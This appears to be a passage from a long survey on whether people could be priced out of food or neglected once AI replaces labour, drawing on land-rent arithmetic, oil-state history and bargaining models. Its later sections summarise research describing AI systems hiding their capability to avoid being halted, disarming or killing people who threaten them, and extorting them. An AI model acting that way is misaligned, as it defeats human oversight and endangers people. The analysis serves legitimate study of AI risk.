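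In the second, producers stop making what people need because people make up too little of the market. This could happen suddenly because some of a plant's costs are fixed. Suppose a fertiliser works costs 10 million coins a year to run, however much it makes. With a million customers, each pays 10 coins towards that. With 10,000 customers, each would have to pay 1,000, and the owner would probably have put the site to another use long before then. The last customers might have money but find nothing to buy, which in Sen's terms is a response failure. Something similar happened to people who rode horses. Towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse, so a horse became less useful in town even though it was as strong as ever.

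In the third, markets become too fast and complex for people to regulate them or take any real part in economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and shelter from a system they can't understand or influence.

Rising rents are less certain than this account suggests. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with a good that machines make ever more cheaply, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a third that stands for all other resources. In this model, land rents rise if and only if total spending on the machine-made good falls. For example, in an economy with 100 units of other resources, where people value land and those resources equally, land earns 60 if 40 units go into machine-made goods. If the machine-made good then becomes 90 percent cheaper and people buy three times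 as much of it, only 12 units go into making it, and rents rise to 88. If they instead buy twenty times as much, 80 units go into making it, and rents fall to 20.

Cheap AI could therefore make land cheaper if people wanted enough of what AI produces. But Song's model assumes that making those goods uses no land. Real data centres and power plants do use land, so the strong desire for AI goods that lowers rents in the model would also increase demand for land.

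Song also calculates each person's share of land use as a weighted average of their shares of purchasing power and land ownership. If the two weights are equal, someone with no land and half the average purchasing power gets a quarter of an equal share.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe an extreme case of people being priced out of food, which they present as possible but not inevitable. Robots win legal rights, join the workforce as legal persons, and become the main producers and consumers. In region after region, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it. Food supplies dwindle, and people protest without effect. Within a few years of the end of agriculture, most of those who remain have starved or died of other side effects, though nobody intended this outcome.

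Firms need buyers, but if robots or a few very rich owners have the money, firms will produce for them. This answers a common objection to the scenario, that firms can't let their customers starve because they need them to buy.

### A hectare of wheat against a hectare of solar panels

Critch and Tsimerman give no figures, but simple arithmetic shows what their scenario requires. The average person consumes 2.9 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day, according to *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (2025). The other inputs are assumed round numbers, chosen to be plausible for a temperate farm.

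A hectare yields 4 tonnes of wheat a year, which sell for $1,000 at $250 a tonne. Seed, fertiliser, machinery and labour cost $700, so the farmer can pay up to $300 in rent. A kilogram of wheat holds about 4 kilowatt-hours of food energy, so the hectare feeds about 15 people who eat nothing else, and a family of four needs a little over a quarter of a hectare.

The same hectare covered with solar panels yields 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, over 60 times the energy in the wheat. At $40 a megawatt-hour, the electricity sells for $40,000. The panels, wiring and upkeep cost $37,000 a year, which leaves $3,000 for rent, ten times what the farmer can offer.

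Land stays in wheat only if people pay enough for the wheat that the farmer can match the highest rent offered for any other use. The price per tonne must be at least (*c* + *R*)/*y*, where *c* is the cost of farming a hectare, excluding rent, *R* is that highest rent per hectare, and *y* is the yield in tonnes per hectare.

| Case | Rent per hectare | Wheat price per tonne | Family's yearly bill for grain |
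|---|---|---|---|
| No rival for the land | $300 | $250 | $265 |
| Solar panels, as above | $3,000 | $925 | $980 |
| The price of power rises by half, to $60 | $23,000 | $5,925 | $6,300 |
| Power stays at $40, panels' yearly cost falls to $10,000 | $30,000 | $7,675 | $8,100 |

At current values, an average adult in the poorer half of the world could draw about $380 a year from what they own. A family of two such adults and two children would have $760, so they could not afford even unmilled grain at $980. If their wealth grew tenfold, as Barnett and colleagues expect, they would have $7,600. They could then pay the bill in the third row, with little left over, but not the bill in the fourth.

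Rent is what remains after costs, so a modest change in the price of power changes it a great deal. A 50% rise in that price multiplies rent almost eightfold, while if power falls to about $37 a megawatt-hour, solar farms can no longer outbid wheat growers for land. Every new solar farm adds to the supply of power and pushes its price down, so the conditions in the bottom rows can last only if AI's demand for electricity keeps outpacing supply, even as panels cover more land.

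That demand can affect households before any farmland changes hands. Where a data centre shares a grid with a town, its operator competes with residents for the electricity that heats their homes, and a family can't move its heating to wherever power is cheap.

### What could keep land growing food

People need little land to stay alive. On the same assumptions, a bare diet of wheat for eight billion people would take about 530 million hectares, or about 4 percent of the world's roughly 13 billion hectares of ice-free land. Not renting that land to solar companies would mean giving up $1.6 trillion a year at the rent in the second row, or $16 trillion at the rent in the fourth. Whoever collected such rents could afford to leave people their fields, but an owner who preferred the rent would have to be forced to do so.

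Solar panels and data centres also don't need good soil, so they can go where nobody farms, in deserts and perhaps at sea. This matters more than the total area because it limits what a solar company will pay for a wheat field. If building in the desert costs the company an extra $2,000 a hectare each year for cables and lost power, it won't pay a farmer's landlord more than $2,000 a hectare, even if each hectare of panels earns $30,000 after costs. Wheat would then cost $675 a tonne, and the family's bill would be about $710. At current values, two average adults from the poorer half of the world could just pay it, but they would have nothing left for water or fuel.

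Putting solar panels in deserts would spare farmland until the deserts were full. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) simulates a world in which energy demand grows by 15 percent a year with AI, compared with 2 percent without it. At 15 percent, demand doubles about every five years and grows more than a thousandfold in fifty, so panels that covered a thousandth of the usable desert today would cover all of it within fifty years. The simulation assumes this growth rate, and no economy has sustained anything close to it for that long. The paper describes collecting solar power in space as the obvious next step, which would relieve the pressure on land if it came in time and cost less than putting panels on farmland.

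Zoning would be simpler. A law that reserves farmland for food removes the solar company's bid, so the rent falls back to what farmers can pay. It costs the state only the taxes it could have raised on the higher rent. Similar rules could reserve a share of electricity or water for households. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, such laws don't protect people because they have become a minority of voters before the farmland is lost. High land prices would be unlikely to starve people who could still pass a zoning law, so the scenario depends mainly on their loss of political power.

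Zoning has limits even with a friendly government. It keeps land under crops, but a labourer with no wage can't buy wheat even at $250 a tonne. It also does nothing about the pollution in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, which poisons people but doesn't harm machines.

### Wages so far

If wages are moving toward the cost of computing, labour's share of income should be falling, and in the United States it is. Workers received 52.7 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). By another measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

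Most of the fall in labour's share of national income came before AI could have caused it. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that the share peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least two-thirds of the decline had happened by the 2010s. The Federal Reserve official Barr, quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), dates the start of the decline to 2001. AI may have contributed to the latest drop of a point or two, but that drop is too small and too recent to tell.

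A falling share doesn't make anybody hungry by itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that hourly pay, after inflation, rose by 0.7 percent over the year, so workers are earning more from a smaller share of a larger output. Barnett's critics can fairly point to this, but both sides would expect pay to be growing today, because wages in Korinek and Suh's 20-year simulation also rise at first and collapse only as machines approach the last tasks.

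## The view that those in control will neglect people they do not need

A third group of writers doubts that governments would adopt measures that could keep people alive after their wages collapsed, even though many of these, such as a law reserving farmland for food, would cost little. These writers worry mainly about owner control, where people still decide who gets the output. They argue that states and employers have looked after ordinary people largely because they needed them, and that AI would end that need.

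### Why states have invested in their people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, modern states get labour, taxes and soldiers from their citizens. A state that needs skilled workers builds schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues credit investment in education with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations.

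The village labourer's case shows when self-interest alone is enough to make a ruler support someone. Suppose the labourer earns 100 coins a month and pays 20 of them in tax. Work then stops for two months, and keeping the labourer alive costs the state 60 coins a month. A ruler who cares only about revenue will pay, because six months of taxes will recover the 120 coins once work resumes. If machines have taken the job for good, the ruler never gets the money back and needs some other reason to spend it.

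Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful actors would usually have no other reason to look after people they do not need. They think the powerful care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can remove rulers, by voting or by revolt. AI that replaces workers would eliminate the financial reason and weaken the political one. They dispute the common reply that some jobs will always go to humans. Parents may well prefer human teachers, for example, but the state would have little reason to fund schools that train workers nobody will hire. Competition between countries also discourages redistribution, because a state that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind one that doesn't.

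Kulveit and colleagues expect the change to be gradual. As AI profits replace wages as the main source of tax revenue, a government loses less by cutting services or civil liberties. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. Automated police and armies would remove another restraint, because soldiers recruited from the population can refuse orders or let the government fall if it mistreats people too badly.

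Being useful has never guaranteed good treatment, though. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that citizens of ancient Athens had time for philosophy and politics because slaves did the work. The slaves were fed because they were indispensable, but they could not vote. Historically, then, being needed has been more closely tied to being kept alive than to having a political say.

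### When the rich can do without everyone else

Carvalho's own argument is about class relations. Owners of capital have always needed workers, and European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because strikes and riots threatened their factories and their safety. AI and humanoid robots could remove the threat to production by replacing the workers who might strike, and AI surveillance could reduce the danger of revolt.

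Carvalho thinks the result would be worse than feudalism. A feudal lord specialised in violence and couldn't grow food or run an estate alone. He needed peasants, a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, lived among them, and by custom owed them protection. An owner of robots would need none of these people and could live apart from them, so Carvalho expects shared identity and sympathy to fade as well.

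An example from Carvalho shows how this could also undermine the state. A family owns a car factory, sells the cars, and spends the profits on food, clothes and household staff. The state taxes the company's profit, the wages and the family's purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that farm its land and clean its house, there are no transactions left to tax. The family might live as well as before while the state loses the money that paid for other people's food. The state could still tax the land or the robots themselves, but only if it could make the family pay.

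Carvalho presents this as a "tail risk", an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, and the argument is a chain of plausible steps with little data behind it. Writers on AI mostly look to oil-producing states for evidence about what rulers do when they stop needing their people's work.

### What oil does to democracy

A rentier state is funded by resource income, or "rents", instead of taxes on its people's work. People who hold the neglect view see such states as a preview of life when AI systems control production. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the strongest version of this argument. It claims that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, that their governments have no incentive to look after people, and that most of their citizens live in abject poverty.

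Scholars of oil states disagree much more than the AI literature suggests about whether rulers neglect people they do not need. Those who developed rentier-state theory in the 1980s expected oil rulers to spend generously on their people to keep them quiet. Later mathematical models of politics predicted neglect, because educated citizens bring an oil ruler little revenue and may cause trouble. On the earlier view, people could lose their political voice and still eat well, so the evidence on democracy and the evidence on welfare should be considered separately.

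In 2011, Haber and Menaldo published the main challenge to the idea that resource wealth harms democracy. They used statistical models and data from 1800 to 2006 to compare each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries, such as geography, could not produce the result. They found no sign that resource wealth kept countries autocratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and showed that most of those two centuries provide no evidence about oil's effects. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing at least $500 worth of oil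 per person.

Haber and Menaldo had also noted that most of the 53 resource-reliant states they looked at grew more democratic over time. But democracy was spreading nearly everywhere, and Andersen and Ross found that it spread much faster in countries without oil. They argue that a change in who collected the money explains when the curse appeared. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and rulers gained an income that did not depend on their citizens.

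This is good evidence that such an income helps autocrats stay in power. It is much weaker evidence about how the income affects established democracies, because Andersen and Ross tested whether autocracies became democratic, not whether democracies collapsed.

### What oil does to living standards

The economic version of the curse dates from 1995, when Sachs and Warner found that countries more dependent on exporting raw materials had grown more slowly since 1970. Brückner, Bou Habib and Lokanc (2023), in *Natural Resources, State Ownership, and Economic Development*, reproduced that finding and explained why it misleads. A country that became rich from oil before 1970 may grow slowly afterwards and still be rich. A country whose other industries fail will also look more "dependent" on oil, even if it pumps no more than before.

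When they compared income levels instead, using resource income per person, they no longer found a curse. In their data for 2020, a country with twice the resource income per person of another would be about 7 percent richer on average. Poverty was also lower in resource-rich countries, and inequality was no different. The benefits were greatest in countries that combined extensive state ownership with good institutions. Human development, a measure combining health, schooling and income, barely rose with resource wealth. One standard deviation more resource income went with a hundredth of a standard deviation more human development.

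These comparisons rule out the claim that living on oil usually impoverishes a population. But an average can hide neglect in particular countries, because it can combine a few generous states, such as Oman, with a few brutal ones, such as Equatorial Guinea.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in charge from the 1970s. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money. The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, whose oil boom began only in the 1990s, but about one baby in nine was still dying after some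 fifteen years of oil money. The figures also contradict *Position* on Oman, which is one of the best examples of an oil state that looked after its people.

Oman's generosity began suddenly. Sultan Said started receiving oil revenue in the 1960s but refused to spend it on the population. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." A left-wing rebellion in the south grew into a movement to take over the country. Many of its fighters cared less about Marxism than about hunger and oppression. In 1970, with rebels threatening the north as well, Said's son Qaboos and his British backers removed the sultan.

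Qaboos had concluded that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 to 68 in three years and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Military spending grew as well, because oil could pay for both.

Eibl and Hertog then tested whether fear of revolution had the same effect elsewhere. They compared each country where a mass movement seriously threatened the regime with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of unthreatened countries that had followed the same path before the threat. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of the threat. The table gives the average gap over the following 15 years for movements that, like Oman's, wanted to take over the central government.

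| Outcome | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrolment | +15.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Primary school enrolment | +9.7 points | −5.9 points |
| Equal access to health care (scale of 0 to 4) | +0.25 | −0.01 |
| Equal access to education (scale of 0 to 4) | +0.22 | −0.09 |

Separatist movements had no such consistent effect. Rulers can't easily buy off people who want their own country, and usually treat them as a military problem. Rulers of oil-poor countries lacked the money to pay for both soldiers and clinics.

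The estimates are based on 7 to 16 threatened oil countries, depending on the outcome. The effect was clear only for left-wing movements, which tend to demand redistribution. Eibl and Hertog did not measure hunger or deaths in this test, nor did they show that oil rulers who face no threat treat people worse than other rulers do. Still, both the history of Oman and the statistics suggest that rulers who had plenty of money and did not need their people's work shared the money when they feared losing power.

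The amount that rulers share may also matter. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that distributing a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict but a small share can trigger it, and that direct payments to people are the most effective way to keep the peace. A ruler who shares a little out of fear could therefore end up worse off than one who shares nothing.

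### Norway and Kuwait

Norway didn't need a rebellion because, when it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine put its oil fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not.

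Kuwait is a monarchy, and like Norway it has far lower child mortality than the world average. Part of the reason might be that citizens are a minority of Kuwait's residents, so the ruling family has fewer people to satisfy with the same oil. But a small population can't be enough, since Equatorial Guinea has fewer people than Oman and had about as much resource income per person. Eibl and Hertog find that revolutionary movements also pushed other Arabian monarchies to expand welfare quickly, including some with no palace coup and no colonial power.

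The institutions Norway had before it found oil therefore best explain why it shared the wealth with its people, and rulers' fear of revolt best explains why the Gulf states did. Equatorial Guinea had neither such institutions nor rulers who feared revolt. A small population makes it cheaper for a ruler to be generous but doesn't give him a reason to be.

### Whether fear would still work

Drago and Laine acknowledge the evidence from Oman but give three reasons not to rely on it. The ruler still has an incentive to neglect people, a ruler who has bought peace can return to repression, and AI could make revolt hopeless by spotting every plot and replacing soldiers with drones.

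Oman's history weakens the point about returning to repression. The rebels had lost by 1976, and the state has kept up its services ever since. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. But this explanation still relies on rulers fearing their opponents, and that fear would fade if opponents could no longer organise. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these systems reduce later unrest.

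In a rough example with invented numbers, a ruler who cares only about money collects 1 billion coins a month in rents, and feeding a million people costs 60 million. Feeding them is worthwhile if hunger would raise the chance of overthrow by more than 6 percentage points. If AI makes the rents ten times larger and food costs the same, the threshold falls to 0.6 points. AI could therefore make the ruler more or less willing to pay for food, because it increases the wealth the ruler could lose but reduces the chance of losing it. If surveillance brought that chance close to zero, feeding people would not be a good investment however wealthy the ruler became.

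The same numbers support the best objection to the neglect view. Feeding everyone would take 0.6 percent of the larger income, so a ruler would need only a little kindness or vanity to do it. Many rulers may well have that much, but Equatorial Guinea shows that some do not. Its government could easily have afforded basic health care for every child but didn't provide it.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

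An oil state needs engineers, officials and above all soldiers, even if many of the workers are foreigners. Its oil will eventually run out, which gives it a reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them. It also sells to countries whose wealth comes from human work. An economy run by AI might not depend on people in any of these ways, so those in control could neglect people more than any oil state has.

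The record is also hard to interpret because foreign powers influenced how rulers treated their people. British diplomats pressed Sultan Said for years to build hospitals and schools, and they helped to depose him when he wouldn't. A state with the most advanced AI and an automated army might have no patron who could pressure or remove its ruler.

The comparison can also fail because the state never gets the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the United Kingdom after automation and finds that ordinary corporate tax would collect almost none of the profit from AI. Companies in Britain would pay licence fees for their AI and deduct them from their taxable profits, and competition would remove most of the profit that remained. A tax on robots would raise some money but would not tax the profit from AI. Only a levy on AI revenue, or on the profits as they leave the country,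 would do that.

A country in that position would resemble an oil producer of the 1950s, before governments took the rents from foreign companies. By Andersen and Ross's reasoning, its government would not gain the independence from its citizens that protects autocrats. But it might be unable to pay to feed its people, even if it wanted to. Carvalho adds that AI companies could also punish such countries by refusing them service. Neglect is mainly a danger in the few states that host the AI companies or can tax them, while most others face a shortage of revenue.

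### Whether voters can keep redistribution going

In a democracy, people don't have to be profitable to get help from the state. Retired people in rich countries do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, yet they receive some of the largest payments the state makes, partly because they vote in large numbers and younger voters expect to grow old. If most people lost their jobs and lived on state payments, no party could win an election by promising to let them starve. Elections and a free press are also thought to prevent famine.

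Those who hold the neglect view answer that people's right to vote may depend on their being useful. Drago and Laine illustrate this with an account of ancient warfare from McInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and as they became the decisive force in war, power spread and inequality fell. Automated armies and industries would concentrate military power again, in the hands of their owners, who might then see no reason to keep obeying election results.

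The ancient evidence is thin. Assyria also equipped large armies with iron, and its kings were despots. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy, so voters don't need to be soldiers. But they have always been workers and taxpayers, including in Norway. Drago and Laine put oil's share of Norwegian state revenue at about 30 percent, and much of the rest comes from people's work and spending. Norway shows that a strong democracy can manage a large resource income without harming its people, but there is no example yet of a democracy surviving when the state needs almost nothing from its voters.

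*Position* concludes that legislators should pass taxes on AI now, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. The evidence from oil supports acting early, since good institutions helped most where they existed before the money arrived, and Oman's welfare state outlasted the threat that created it. Early taxes would do most for people whose governments can tax AI companies' income. Elsewhere, a majority could vote for a basic income but have too little to tax to fund it.

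## The view that safety depends on leverage or on the AI's concern for people

A tax on AI companies can feed people only if someone can enforce it. Under autonomous control, AI systems would run the farms and power stations, so there would be no human owner to tax, vote out or threaten. The fourth view holds that people would then keep their food only if the AI systems stood to lose something by letting them go without, or cared whether they lived.

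*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test the hope that people and AI will keep needing each other and so keep treating each other well. "Mutualism" is the biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni concludes that people eventually lose their leverage as AI becomes more capable, and that only alignment protects them after that. This conclusion depends on assumptions that other writers dispute, especially that an AI would always have a use for more resources.

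### What a bargain guarantees

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two parties would settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over that point.

In an invented example, a labourer grew 70 kilograms of grain a month on common land until a landowner fenced most of it off. The two can now harvest 150 kilograms by working together. Without a deal, the labourer can gather 10 kilograms from what is left of the common, and the landowner can harvest 60 with machines. Under Nash's rule, the labourer gets *x* kilograms, where *x* maximises (*x* − 10)(150 − *x* − 60). This gives the labourer 50 kilograms and the landowner 100, so each is 40 kilograms better off than without a deal.

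Both sides prefer this bargain to none, and no grain is wasted. But the labourer used to have 70 kilograms and needs 60 to survive. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which can be far below what it had before they met. A landowner who wanted the labourer back at work next month would have to pay at least 60, but would have no selfish reason to restore the old 70.

Nash's rule also has a version for unequal bargaining power. A landowner who is more patient, or who can make a final offer and stick to it, might take three-quarters of the joint gain instead of half. The labourer would then end up with 30 kilograms.

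The model applies even if the two sides never negotiate, as long as each can help or harm the other and what each gets depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. Mohseni assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, and makes no claim about what goes on inside them. Below, "care" means a tendency to give up some of those goals for people's benefit.

### How long trade can protect people

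Mohseni's model has one unit of resources, which stands for all land, energy and materials. People get a share and the AI gets the rest.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The share of resources that people get |
| *s* | How productive resources are in human hands, set at 1 before AI |
| κ (kappa) | Capability: how much the AI achieves with one unit of resources |
| θ (theta) | Independence: the fraction of its productivity the AI keeps without people's help |
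| γ (gamma) | The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of κ |
| α (alpha) | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to people's welfare, from 0 to 1 |

People's welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is the productivity of resources and *x* is the share people have. Before AI, they had all the resources at a productivity of 1, which gives a welfare of about 0.63. To match that level, they need a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need a share of 0.25 to live as well as before.

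An AI with no concern for people (α = 0) and a capability of 100 would achieve 100 units of whatever it pursues if it had everyone's help and all the resources. People help only if they get enough to keep their work and institutions going, say 5 percent of resources. If the AI gives them less, its productivity drops to a fraction θ of its level with their help.

| Independence θ | AI keeps everything and works alone | AI gives people 25% and has their help | Most the AI would give |
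|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 75 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 75 | 20% |
| 1.0 | 100 | 75 | 0% |

Trade can restore people's former welfare only while θ is below 0.75. At 0.8 they can get at most a fifth of the resources, which leaves them with about 87 percent of their former welfare, and at full independence they get nothing. Raising κ from 100 to 1,000 multiplies every output in the table by ten but changes none of the AI's choices. An AI that needed people to repair its power lines would have to trade with them, even if it were much more intelligent than an AI that could do its own repairs and so didn't have to trade.

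Below 0.75 a good bargain is possible, but people may not get it. An AI strong enough to dictate terms would give people either the minimum that keeps them working or what they would have without a deal, whichever is worth more to them. Suppose having no deal would leave people with half their former welfare. The AI then has to offer them only that half, which takes less than a tenth of the resources, even if it can do nothing without people. In one path Mohseni simulates, where resources become three times as productive and the AI's bargaining power grows early, people fall below their former welfare when θ is about 0.34, although trade could in principle have protected them until 0.67.

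### The power to impose costs

People who are no longer useful might still be able to do damage. If a fully independent AI would lose 30 of its 100 units in a conflict, it would keep 70 by refusing people their quarter and 75 by granting it. At full independence, γ has to exceed 0.25 for the threat of damage to secure that quarter. People's usefulness and their power to do damage add together, so they can hold out for a share of at most 1 − θ + γ. If θ is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, that share is 0.3, which is enough, whereas usefulness alone would give them 0.2 and the power to do damage alone would give them 0.1.

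Threats can stop working as the AI becomes more capable, because γ is a fraction of its capability. If people can still destroy only 30 units when the AI's capability doubles from 100 to 200, γ falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The AI then gets 170 by refusing and 150 by conceding, so it refuses. For threats to keep working, the damage people can do has to grow as fast as the AI's capability.

An AI held back only by threats would also do better if the people threatening it were gone. In the model, people's power to do damage only protects them, but outside the model it also gives the AI a motive to disarm or kill them. *But why would the AI kill us* makes a similar argument, that people who have just built one superintelligence could build a second, and killing them may be easier than making everything safe against that rival. Those who disagree answer that a superintelligence could assign several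 AI guards to every living person using a trivial share of its resources.

People would also need to know when their leverage was running out. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI does better by hiding its ability, as long as it loses little by hiding and highly capable systems are not too common. Even a well-aligned AI does better by hiding if it expects to do good by continuing to run. Capability tests would then be least informative when people most needed them, so Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Mohseni also wants AI to be bound to future terms while people can still stop it, because terms agreed later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

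### How much the AI would have to care

Once people are neither useful nor dangerous to the AI, it leaves them a share of the resources only if it cares about them. If the AI's capability is 100, leaving people a quarter of the resources means it achieves 25 fewer units of its own goal, while people gain 0.63 units of welfare. An AI that gives welfare the weight α and its own goal the weight 1 − α leaves them this share only if 0.63α is greater than 25(1 − α), so α must be above about 0.98. In general, if the AI's capability is κ and people need a share *h*, α must exceed κ*h*/(κ*h* + 0.63).

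The table shows this lower bound, together with the exact requirement for an AI that can dictate terms.

| Capability κ | Lower bound, *s* stays at 4 | Dictating AI, *s* stays at 4 | Lower bound, *s* rises with κ | Dictating AI, *s* rises with κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The direction in which the required alignment changes is meaningful, but a value such as 0.98 is not meaningful by itself, because it depends on the units used to measure the AI's goal and people's welfare. If human productivity stays constant while the AI finds ever better uses for resources, the alignment people need approaches perfection. If *s* grows at the same rate as κ, people need an ever smaller share, only 1 percent at a capability of 100, and moderate alignment remains enough.

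Productivity in human hands probably can't keep pace forever, because people need food and warmth. If people's share of all resources could never fall below 4 percent, about the share of ice-free land needed to feed everyone a bare wheat diet, the lower bound would be 0.86 at a capability of 100 and 0.98 at 1,000, so the old problem would return later. Growing crops indoors or making food without farmland would reduce that 4 percent minimum.

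There may also be many AI systems, and generous ones would grow more slowly. A system that leaves people a quarter of its resources has less to invest than a copy that leaves them nothing, so the selfish copies multiply unless penalties take more than a quarter of their resources on average. If monitors confiscate half the resources of each selfish copy they catch, catching 60 percent of the copies takes 30 percent of their resources on average, which is enough, but catching 40 percent takes only 20 percent, which is too little.

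Monitoring works less well if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because every selfish copy is also a bad monitor. With the stricter monitoring in this example, selfish copies die out if they make up less than a sixth of the population and take over if they make up more. Building one very kind system would not help much. In a related result of Mohseni's, kind systems give their resources away, the other systems grow, and people's share eventually drops to the level of their former welfare or below.

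### Why being needed may not raise anyone's pay

The argument so far has treated people as one bargaining party, but most of them would compete with each other for deals with the AI. Suppose the AI needs a crew to maintain its power lines, and the crew's work is worth 40 units to it. Five towns can each supply a crew, and each town would have 10 units if it made no deal. If one town asks for 30, another can ask for 29 and take the job, and the undercutting stops only at 10. The town that wins is then no better off than the towns that lose. The result would be the same if the work were worth 4,000 units to the AI, because it could still get a crew from another town for about 10.

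This applies to most of the people whose survival is in question. In Sen's cyclone example, landowners needed labour to bring in a harvest, but not any particular labourer. Suppliers can avoid this problem if they bargain jointly, as a union does, or if one group alone controls something the AI can't replace. Competition among AI systems for human help raises people's share, but never above 1 − θ, and that limit falls to zero as the systems become independent.

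Control over a bottleneck might therefore protect only the people who hold it. Mohseni considers a case where an elite of 5 percent of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as computing. The elite stays above its former welfare without any alignment until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. Most of that gap comes from assuming that the majority bargains more weakly and would suffer more in a breakdown. If the majority is instead assumed to match the elite in both bargaining strength and ability to withstand a breakdown, it needs no alignment when θ is 0.5. The example shows how far average figures can mislead about who is safe, but it is not evidence that an elite would come out so far ahead.

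### The argument that people are cheap to keep alive

Barnett is more hopeful in the discussion that follows *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024). Barnett grants that AI systems will find it easier to harm people as people lose influence, but adds that the systems will also have less to gain by it. Hunter-gatherers almost never stand in the way of a modern city-dweller's plans, so the city-dweller has no reason to attack them, but they would have far more enemies if they ran the world's governments.

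Hunter-gatherers are an awkward example, because farmers and settlers took most of their land without needing to see them as a threat. Barnett considers a similar objection about wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests rather than out of hostility. Barnett thinks people would fare better than animals for three reasons. First, people can negotiate and make agreements. Second, AI systems might protect less capable beings in general, because each system expects newer ones to overtake it. Third, people might enhance their own abilities enough to keep a place in the new economy. Barnett expects people to have at least a comfortable retirement.

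A critic in the same discussion replies that a bargain between unequal parties can turn into extortion. AI systems could demand payment for not attacking, then demand more as attacking became easier for them. Eventually they might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting, and even this would count as an agreement that benefits both sides, because the alternative is a painful death. The critic also thinks that Barnett relies too much on human experience of law. Most people follow norms because they want to, so only a small minority needs policing. If AI systems lacked that wish, all of them would need policing, including the ones that served as police.

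Other defenders of the hopeful view have estimated how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. An early estimate was between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually use, since it would mainly avoid a short delay in its industrial growth. A trillionth of humanity's annual income is about $100. Human societies spend far more than that on causes few of their members care much about, such as protecting obscure species.

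Mohseni's 25 percent is much larger than these tiny fractions because it is the share people would need to live as well as before, out of the resources available at one time. The hopeful estimates cover only what people would need to survive, as a fraction of everything the AI might ever reach, including other stars. If people needed only a billionth of resources, Mohseni's lower bound at a capability of 100 would fall from 0.98 to less than one in six million, so almost any trace of concern would be enough.

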